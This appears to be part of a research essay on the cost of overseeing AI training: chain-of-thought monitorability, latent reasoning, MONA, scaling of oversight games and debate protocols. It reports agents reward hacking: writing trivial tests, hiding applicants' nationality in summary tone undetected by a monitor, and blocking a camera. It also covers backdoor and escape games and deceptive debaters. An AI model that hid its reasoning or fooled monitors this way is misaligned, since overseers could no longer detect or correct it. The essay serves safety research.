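Researchers sometimes measure readability separately. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the written reasoning, and explicitly leaves to other tests whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning. OpenAI's tests partly combine the two, because a monitor can fail either when it misunderstands the trace or when the relevant reasoning isn't there.

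None of these experiments compares a model's steps with the ones a person would have chosen. OpenAI's proof tests come close, but they measure whether a monitor can identify the theorems the model used, and a monitor could do that for a proof no mathematician would have thought of. Silver and colleagues made a similar comparison in Go by counting how often AlphaGo Zero chose the same move as a professional. Until someone does this for reasoning traces, nobody can say whether the traces fit Gwern's prediction that models become more human-like and then diverge.

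A developer who needs only readable text may face a very small penalty, as DeepSeek did. But one who needs steps that match a human decomposition might have to change how the model solves the problem, and none of the penalties measured so far include the effect of that change.

### Reasoning in internal states

Requiring a written trace hasn't put overseen systems at much of a disadvantage so far, because the best unrestricted systems have also reasoned in text. That would change if a model could do its long reasoning internally. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly before writing the next token. This lets it reason for longer without writing more. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that internal reasoning limits what an overseer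 can see, even if nothing in training encourages the model to hide its reasoning.

Opaque serial depth is one way to quantify the problem. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts the measure from earlier work at Google DeepMind. It is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through something readable, such as a written token. A hypothetical model with 100 layers can perform a chain of about 100 layers between tokens. If it runs half of those layers ten times instead of once, the chain grows to 50 + 10 × 50 = 550 layers.

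Performance comparisons don't yet show internal reasoning replacing text. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier internal-reasoning methods did worse than written reasoning in models above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap widened with scale. On that evidence, requiring text would have been a competitive advantage that grew with scale. The paper's looped model, LOTUS, closed the gap at 3 billion parameters and completed its thinking phase 2.5 to 6.9 times faster.

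If thinking takes 80% of the time needed for an answer, the whole answer would arrive about 1.9 to 3.2 times faster with those speedups. A developer who insisted on text would give up that speed. This is a penalty in waiting time, which may differ from the penalty in computation because LOTUS processes many internal positions in parallel. A result at 3 billion parameters doesn't show what happens in much larger models.

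LOTUS still needs written reasoning for training. Each internal position is trained to predict a token in a written step, and the method didn't work as well without this supervision. A developer might therefore be able to recover some of the steps from the model, though the predicted tokens might not capture everything the model computes.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that internal reasoning worked best with a single extra pass through the layers, and that adding a written trace improved performance by more than the two methods' separate gains combined. It attributes this to the trace dividing the problem into steps while the extra pass improves the work within each step. If this holds for larger models, the most competitive system will still write out a decomposition, but more of the work within each step will be invisible.

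Astra may be an early example. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses recurrent depth, and that OpenAI said it had limited the technique's use. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that recurrent depth doesn't itself suppress a model's written reasoning. It may reduce the number of reasoning tokens a model needs, but so does making an ordinary model larger.

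The penalty for requiring models to reason in text will depend on how much further looping improves performance. If one extra pass remains the best choice, developers lose little by keeping models shallow. If deeper internal reasoning starts to perform better, a developer that keeps its models reasoning in text will fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI has said it won't accept a loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models' alignment generalises, but the system card doesn't specify the limit.

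## Whether the overseer keeps pace with the model

A readable trace helps only if the overseer can judge what she reads. Even when a task divides neatly into steps, the penalty can grow if the model improves faster than the people and AI assistants judging those steps.

A widening gap between the model and the overseer hurts the developer in two ways. The overseer needs more time and help to judge each decision, and she rejects more good actions, like Christiano's particle accelerator, because she can't see why they are good. Suppose judging a decision takes as much compute as making it. If she judges every decision during training, the compute multiplier is 2. If judging comes to take nine times as much compute, the multiplier rises to 10. The developer can reduce this compute by having her judge only a sample of decisions, as Christiano suggested, but she would still reject good actions.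 If the best action is worth 10 units and the best one she can recognise is worth 8, training pushes the model towards the action worth 8, however many decisions she judges.

Most experiments on this problem measure how accurately an overseer judges a model's work, but the penalty depends on how well a system performs after training on those judgements. An accurate overseer can still train a bad system. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the overseer accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts are correct 93% of the time. If the overseer always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that kind earns more reward on average than a right answer, and enough training could lead the model to produce little else.

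### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, did train systems under an overseer, using the kind of myopic training that Byrnes criticised. Their version, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, works as follows:

1. The agent takes one action, such as writing tests for a program.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
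3. Training reinforces the action according to this estimate and any immediate reward.
4. The agent carries on with the task, but the rewards for its later actions have no effect on how training treats the earlier one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + expected sum of later rewards,

while MONA chooses the one that maximises

immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

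The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer approves early steps when she can see where they lead. But training doesn't encourage plans whose early steps make sense only because of a later payoff she didn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues call such a plan a multi-step reward hack if it needs at least two steps to earn a high reward that the developer wouldn't have wanted to give.

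A MONA agent provably has no incentive to control future states or rewards. But it does have an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, so the method can't prevent exploitation that takes a single action, such as telling users what they want to hear. The developer has to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

### What MONA prevented and what it gave up

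Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they did not cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

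In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of an English applicant more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could have without using nationality.

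The last environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. An agent trained in the ordinary way put one block in the camera's line of sight and then collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single block, as intended.

MONA earned less of the measured reward in all three environments, which Farquhar and colleagues say is true almost by definition. Whether the loss matters commercially depends on what the extra reward was for. Nobody would pay for code that passes only trivial tests, so a developer loses nothing by avoiding it. In the artificial loan data, however, a lender who secretly used nationality would make more accurate decisions, which would put an honest lender at a disadvantage. That disadvantage comes from obeying the rule against using nationality, so any method that enforced the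 rule would create it.

The environments contain bad strategies for the agent to discover, so they don't show how much a system would lose by missing good ones. Farquhar and colleagues think agents trained with MONA could become superhuman, but would find it difficult or impossible to learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37. They present MONA as preparation for systems whose exploits nobody can detect, and don't recommend it for current systems, whose exploits they expected developers to be able to detect and fix.

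### When the overseer's foresight gets worse

In the grid environment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a weaker overseer by adding random errors to perfect approval, which they had calculated from the intended behaviour. They also varied the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards training takes into account. The agent did the task properly with a one-step horizon when approval was accurate, but it needed a longer horizon when approval was noisier. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. A developer whose overseer falls behind the model therefore has to accept worse performance or allow more of the planning that MONA is meant to prevent.

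The developer could instead get better approval from other sources, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets or whole research projects. These sources are allowed to be slow because the agent needs approval only during training, but each judgement would take more resources. A prediction market can also bring the exploit back, since traders might notice a hidden code in a loan summary and predict a high reward without mentioning the reason.

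Basing approval on results would take fewer resources, but it removes the protection. In the loan task, the researchers tried scoring each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision, then checking whether that decision was correct. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. Math-Shepherd scores steps in much the same way.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the grid task with learned ones.

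| Training | Exploited the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | not given |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best calibrated learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent was safe but mostly failed to do anything useful. Byrnes predicted this for process-based supervision, but the result is weak evidence for his view because the runs were pilots with a reduced training budget, and the agent may not have trained enough. More training might close much of the gap, in which case the penalty would be extra computation rather than a limit on performance.

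### How success changes with the gap in ability

Neither MONA experiment varied the abilities of the overseer and the agent across a range of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with four games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, which they call the Houdini. They gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

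1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below her opponent therefore wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able to play, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, then level off once further intelligence no longer helps. The slope of the rising part is how many points of skill a model gains in the game for each point of general ability.

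| Game | What the overseer has to do | Which side gains more from general ability | Overseer's success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify one secret killer among six players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | Overseer; the debaters barely gain | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
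| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer; the opponent barely gains | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, whereas a player choosing at random in the other games would almost never win.

According to these slopes, if the overseer and the system she oversees improve by the same amount, her chances rise in three of the four games. If the system improves more than she does, her chances generally fall in all four. So the trend depends on how quickly developers can improve trusted overseers and on how good their best models become.

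The backdoor result may also be less worrying than it looks from the slope. More capable models planted working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect. On the other hand, the researchers told the models to misbehave, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might be better at it. Chatbot Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of general ability. And because nobody trained a system on the overseers' verdicts, the games measure the accuracy of oversight but don't directly measure the competitiveness penalty.

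### Chains of overseers

A developer may be able to cross a large gap in smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, much as in iterated amplification. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

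Whether a chain helps depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. In this invented example, the final system is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each side's skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | Success in one step | Best number of steps | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
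| 800 points | 24% | 6 | 86% |
| 200 points | 1% | 4 | 3.4% |
| −200 points | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |

In the top row, two steps of 500 points leave the overseer 300 points ahead in each contest, so she wins each with probability 0.85 and both with probability 0.72. In the bottom row, she starts each contest at a disadvantage even when the step is tiny, so further steps only add chances to fail. Engels and colleagues found more generally that chains can help a great deal in games that favour the overseer, while a single step appears best in games that favour her opponent.

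The success rates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so using chains didn't make oversight reliable there. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a mistake in overseeing one model might make the next mistake more likely. Each step adds to the penalty because the developer has to train and check another model before moving on to the next.

### Flaws that neither side can find

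A capable assistant doesn't always know where an argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which nearly every step was correct and neither side could locate the mistake. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be a product of smaller primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that factors exist, so she knows that one of the two claims is false. To say which, she would have to make progress on factoring the number, which is far harder.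 The dishonest debater can keep dividing each range, and almost every piece a judge inspects will be true. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the two sides' arguments look so different, but the arguments in their physics debates were harder to tell apart.

They also describe a strategy in which the dishonest debater makes a relevant claim that is about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong, and argues that it supports the answer. He then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, he either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

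A judge who can't ask where the flaw is has to look for it at random. If one step in 10,000 is wrong and she checks 100, she has a 1% chance of finding it. But if a false conclusion required flaws in at least 5% of the steps, she would have a more than 99% chance of finding one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, but they think many important decisions have neither kind of argument.

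This matters for the competitiveness penalty because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in a conclusion but unable to write an argument a layperson could check, because her confidence rests on concepts and experience the layperson lacks. A model could be in the same position. An overseer who can't tell its sound argument from an obfuscated one must either reject both, which lowers performance, or accept both, which gives up oversight. The same limit applies to amplification, where the overseer also relies on subquestions to verify an answer.

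The version of an argument that people could check may even be too long for the AI to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can happen even when the version another AI could check is quite short. For example, if the human version's length were the square of the AI version's, a 10,000-step argument would grow to 100 million steps.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for debate under which nobody has to find the hidden flaw. One model, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low. The two models repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question simple enough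 for a person to judge. When the prover correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, it receives a reward proportional to the size of that error.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify the false one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover therefore earns little reward, while the estimator correctly rates the argument as a whole as unreliable.

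An honest prover can win if she can answer all the subquestions herself and the argument is stable. Stability is measured by a parameter ρ. If each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 100 claims that must all be true, ρ is 100.

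If the only arguments the prover can find are unstable, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe choice, because in that case the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones. But it is also a performance penalty that more computation doesn't remove. A July 2026 version of their paper fixed an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

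The cost of one debate, counted in calls to the prover, is at most proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ / η².

Here q is the number of subclaims at each split, d is the number of levels, n is the length of the question and η is the error allowed in the rewards. The product of the first two factors is 128 when each claim splits into two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and over 10 billion for ten, so the method is practical only when claims split into few subclaims. The allowed error also has to shrink in proportion to 1/ρ^(d+1) for training to produce correct answers. Each extra level therefore multiplies the limit by more than ρ², while multiplying the length of the full argument by q. For deep arguments, debate takes less computation than writing out the full argument only if ρ is small relative to q.

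The overhead is measured in calls to the prover, so a better model doesn't raise the multiplier by itself, but harder questions with deeper arguments do. The formula is an upper bound that leaves out constants, so real debates might need far fewer calls. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since designed a protocol and proved that no other protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can beat it on this class of problems.

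Human time may be less of an obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the number of bits of a debate transcript the judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Making the problem a thousand times larger would add about ten bits, times some constant. But the classic theory of what debate can decide assumes debaters with unlimited computation, and obfuscated arguments are a problem because real debaters have limited computation.

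### Weak judges with strong critics

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simpler form of debate with real judges. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

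| Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone, debater and judge | Gain in the judge's score from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

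Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. The difference in problem-solving ability between critic and judge didn't predict the gain. Where debate worked, it reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. In the two pairings without a clear gain, the judges did much less checking of their own once they had seen the criticism.

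A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, so the overseer doesn't need several rounds of argument. The results also suggest how oversight could keep pace, because a better model is also a better critic. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research that found larger models were better critics but also produced outputs that were harder to criticise. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, because it used only five pairings and tasks whose answers a program could check.

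People also benefit from debate, though not by much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, about eight points better than guessing. The starting point was low partly by design, because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief. Hearing from a single adviser, who might be defending either statement, didn't help. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

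Debate had mixed results for AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. A developer who replaces human judges with cheaper AI ones can't assume debate will help the AI judges in the same way.

### Systems trained under assisted judges

A few 2026 experiments train models on the judges' verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and a judge model decides. The baseline is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model simply rates the answers. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking relative to standard RLAIF. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training under a weaker judge made a model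 more accurate at mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

These results bear more directly on the competitiveness penalty than any measure of a judge's accuracy does, because they concern what the trained model can do. But RLAIF also relies on a judge that the model can exploit. In mathematics, where a program can check the answer, a debate-trained model could beat an RLAIF-trained one and still lose to a model like R1-Zero. On tasks where no program can check the answer, a rival may well use RLAIF. A debate-trained model that cheats less could then have a negative penalty, if the benefit outweighs the extra compute needed to run the critic.

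## Experiments that would distinguish the two outcomes

To find out whether the penalty grows, researchers would have to train overseen and unrestricted systems at several scales and compare them under the same conditions. Khatri and colleagues did something similar for outcome rewards, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes by their fitted curves. A study of oversight could compare four training methods in the same way.

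### Four ways to train the same model

At each scale, the researchers would take four copies of one pretrained model and train them on the same problems.

| Method | Who divides the task | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | The model, if it divides the task at all | The finished result |
| Fixed steps | A designer, in advance | The overseer's approval of each step |
| Chosen steps | The model, as it works | The overseer's approval of each step and of the division |
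| Fixed steps, then distillation | A designer, during training only | The same as fixed steps, after which a fresh copy of the base model learns to give the answers directly |

The whole penalty is the gap between outcome reward and fixed steps. Comparing fixed steps with chosen steps shows how much of it comes from the designer's plan. The distilled model shows how much comes from running the steps in ordinary use, though it no longer produces readable steps.

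The overseer would be a person with an AI assistant of the same scale as the model in training, as in amplification. A second set of runs with a fixed assistant would show how much of any change comes from the overseer falling behind the model, which Agrawal and colleagues' results left open. The overseer would have to approve each step before seeing its results, as in MONA.

Every model would get tasks of about 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, so that the researchers wouldn't mistake a change in task length for a change in the penalty. In half the study, a program would check the results during training. In the other half, the researchers would know the right answers but withhold them during training, for example by using forecasting questions about events after the model's training data ends. The outcome-trained model in that half would learn from a rater's opinion of the finished work, as a rival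 developer's model probably would. The researchers could still score all four systems against the withheld answers.

### What to match and what to measure

Total compute has to include the overseer's assistant, the subquestions, the failed attempts and the distillation. The researchers would report human hours separately. The measured penalty would also depend on whether they count pretraining, which all four methods share. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If oversight had tripled the reinforcement learning, total compute would have risen by only 7%. If reinforcement learning were ten times larger relative to pretraining, the same tripling would raise the total by 55%. The penalty would seem to grow even though the overseen method needed three times as much reinforcement learning in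 both cases, so the study should report the multiplier with and without pretraining.

The researchers also have to vary model size and training compute separately. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a larger model in Khatri and colleagues' study needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match an 8-billion-parameter one. If they increased both together, the researchers couldn't tell which one had changed the penalty.

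Experts who don't know which method produced a piece of work would judge its quality. The researchers would fit a curve of quality against compute for each method, then calculate how much compute the overseen method needs to match the outcome-trained one. They would also count hidden errors, meaning serious mistakes that the experts find in work that passed the checks used in training.

Testing four methods at five model sizes, with three repetitions each, requires 60 runs. Khatri and colleagues used up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run when comparing recipes. At that maximum, the 60 runs would take nearly a million GPU-hours, not counting the overseer or the second kind of task.

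### What each shape of the penalty predicts

| Shape | Multiplier on tasks of fixed length | Another result to expect | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive overhead | Falls towards 1 | The overseer's total work stays about the same as training grows | A growing penalty |
| Constant factor | Stays flat | The overseer's work grows in proportion to training | Both predictions |
| Slower improvement | Rises at every scale | The overseer rejects more of the steps that lead to correct results | A shrinking penalty |
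| Ceiling | Rises until no budget is enough | Extra compute stops helping the overseen system but still helps the outcome-trained one | A shrinking penalty |
| Faster improvement | Falls, possibly below 1 | The overseer rejects fewer of the steps that lead to correct results | A growing penalty |

The strongest evidence against a growing penalty would be a flat or falling multiplier on long tasks with checkable answers, because outcome training has its best signal there. If the multiplier rose even with chosen steps and an assistant that improves along with the model, that would be the strongest evidence against a shrinking penalty.

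If the multiplier rose with fixed steps but not with chosen ones, Sutton's argument would apply to designers' plans and not to oversight itself. If the gap disappeared after distillation, developers could avoid most of the penalty in ordinary use, as Christiano hopes. If the gap remained, the overseer's judgements would be limiting what the model learns. The multiplier might also stay above 1 for checkable tasks and below 1 for the others at every scale. Whether it exceeded 1 would then depend on whether the task is checkable, not on scale, which is the variable both sides argue about.

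### Why a short range of scales misleads

In the earlier invented example, the unrestricted method takes the lead at about 1,700 units of compute. Suppose a study tests both methods at three smaller scales and finds that the decomposed method's error is 14% lower at 10 units, 8% lower at 100 and 2% lower at 1,000. Researchers who reported only the winner at each scale would conclude that decomposition has a lasting advantage.

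Fitting a trend would show that the lead is shrinking, but only if the measurements are precise. The two exponents differ by 0.03. If each error rate has a standard error of 5%, the margin on that difference is about 0.04 either way, so the researchers couldn't rule out a constant lead. Extending the range to 10 million units would cut the margin to about 0.014 and let the researchers see the crossover.

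Small errors in estimating a model's quality also lead to large errors in estimating compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that a 2% change in a language model's loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute. *Skaling* (2026) reports that a widely used scaling law was off by about 3.5% when extrapolated to high-compute runs near the best balance of model size and data. At Qiu and colleagues' ratio, that would be an error of about 70% in compute.

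Real crossovers can be hard to confirm. In an insurance-pricing experiment from *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), one model led with up to about a million training examples and another led with three million or more. At two million, where they crossed, the gap was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) fitted a law that predicted a crossover, but the data were too noisy to show whether it had happened.

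Crossovers aren't always common, however. When *DataDecide* (2025) ranked training datasets by a small experiment at one scale, the rankings mostly held at larger scale, and eight ways of extrapolating from several scales were no more efficient. Researchers who do need to extrapolate should repeat the smallest and largest runs the most, because *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that errors at the ends of the tested range affect the prediction more than errors in the middle.

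### Ten architectures compared

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, measured how a model's built-in structure affects its scaling. They trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They pretrained every model for the same number of steps on the same text, then trained it further on language-understanding tasks.

The standard transformer improved fastest with compute, although it wasn't the best design at every scale. Another design, the Evolved Transformer, combines attention with convolutions, which process neighbouring words together.

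| Size | Test | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | GLUE | 69.3 | 69.6 |
| Smallest | SuperGLUE | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Largest | GLUE | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| Largest | SuperGLUE | 81.5 | 78.3 |

This resembles Sutton's pattern, but an automated search designed the Evolved Transformer, so its extra structure isn't really human knowledge. At the largest size, two other modified transformers each beat the standard one on one of these two tests, though one used about 75% more compute per pass. Tay and colleagues found that some designs predicted text fairly well but did much worse on the later tasks. A study of oversight should therefore judge finished work rather than rely on the training reward.

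### Built-in symmetry

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested a form of structure that is certainly correct. Rotating a scene of colliding objects rotates their later positions in the same way. An equivariant network has this rule built in, while an ordinary one has to learn it. The researchers trained both kinds of transformer to predict collisions, with compute budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations and several combinations of model size and training length at each budget.

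The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary network's at every compute budget. The ordinary network would need about 13 times the compute to halve its error, according to the fitted curve. When data were scarce, however, training the ordinary network on rotated copies of its examples closed the gap, given enough passes through the data.

The estimates don't settle whether the advantage lasts. The fitted exponents were 0.268 for the ordinary network and 0.236 for the equivariant one. Taken literally, they imply that the ordinary network would catch up near 10^27 operations, 100 million times the largest budget tested. But the margins of error overlap, so the advantage could also be constant or growing. The compute figures are also theoretical, and two models with the same figure could differ tenfold in actual training time.

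Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a clearer difference in networks that predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the error by about 28% without built-in symmetry and by about 60% with the most elaborate kind. They also tried encouraging symmetry through the training objective instead of building it into the network, by adding five rotated copies of each example. This multiplied the compute by a constant factor of six without changing the rate of improvement. It is the closest parallel to step approval, which also works through training, but they tried only one such objective.

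A later comparison was more favourable to unrestricted networks. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained networks without built-in rotational symmetry on large datasets. These networks matched the best symmetric ones on a materials benchmark and beat them on most measures of a molecular one, though they needed more passes through the data. Bigi and colleagues warn that tuning either design further could change the result.

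They also offer a way to predict which built-in structure a network doesn't need. They estimate that a network could learn rotations from about 20,000 rotated copies of an example. It would need 30!, or about 10^32, reordered copies to learn that the order in which 30 neighbouring atoms are listed doesn't matter, so nearly all modern designs build that rule in. By analogy, a decomposition that appears often in human text should lose its advantage quickly, while one that a model would rarely discover on its own might keep it.

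The analogy between a built-in symmetry and a human overseer is imperfect. Every correct prediction obeys the symmetry, so building it in never rules out the right answer. An overseer, however, can reject the best step because she doesn't understand it. But with better assistants she can learn to approve more steps, whereas a symmetry is fixed.

### Unequal effort and outdated decompositions

A method can fall behind because fewer people have worked on it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that vision transformers, which assume little about images, needed two to four times less compute than convolutional networks for the same performance. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) then showed that convolutional networks could be competitive, largely by combining design choices that researchers had already examined separately. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) reported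 convolutional networks that matched the published results of vision transformers with comparable compute. At least part of the apparent penalty for built-in structure was therefore a difference in engineering.

Tuning can create a false trend. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) found that the advantage of some newer optimisers fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues found a steady advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the settings correctly for each size, but the advantage quickly vanished with scale when they adjusted them incorrectly. A study of oversight should give each method the same tuning budget at every scale and, ideally, let each method's advocates tune it.

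The hours designers spend also matter. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) says that the main bottleneck in large industrial projects is often the human time needed to develop and debug models.

When researchers test an old decomposition on a new model, as in the comparison of ChatGPT-era multi-agent systems on Gemini 2.0 Flash, they measure how well one design has aged, not the penalty for the best decomposition available. To separate the two, they could keep one decomposition unchanged and have designers make a new one at each scale, with the same number of hours each time. If only the unchanged one fell behind, the penalty would consist mainly of recurring design work.

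### Hidden errors and safety benefits

A benchmark score can count work with undetected mistakes as successful. Suppose an outcome-trained system passes on 90% of tasks and an overseen one on 84%. If experts find serious errors in 15% of the first system's passing work and 3% of the second's, the true success rates are 76.5% and 81.5%, and the penalty changes sign. Bigi and colleagues saw a similar problem with networks that predict forces directly, without ensuring that energy is conserved. These networks often did worse in practical calculations even when their test error was equal or lower.

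Experts will miss some errors too, particularly in work by the most capable models. The researchers could estimate how many by planting known errors in some of the work.

Ordinary performance scores also miss benefits that matter only in unusual situations. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), a small preprint, reports that an ordinary network given examples of every rotation could match the task score of one with built-in symmetry, but never obeyed the symmetry exactly, even with 313 times the parameters and 16 times the data. An overseen system might likewise score the same as its rival on normal tasks but be much less likely to exploit a flaw in its reward. To measure this, the researchers could give all four systems opportunities to cheat, including some that take several steps to set up.

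The experiments should report the safety benefit and the competitiveness penalty separately, rather than subtracting one from the other. A customer who never sees the cheating won't pay extra to avoid it, so a developer could still lose business by choosing the safer system.
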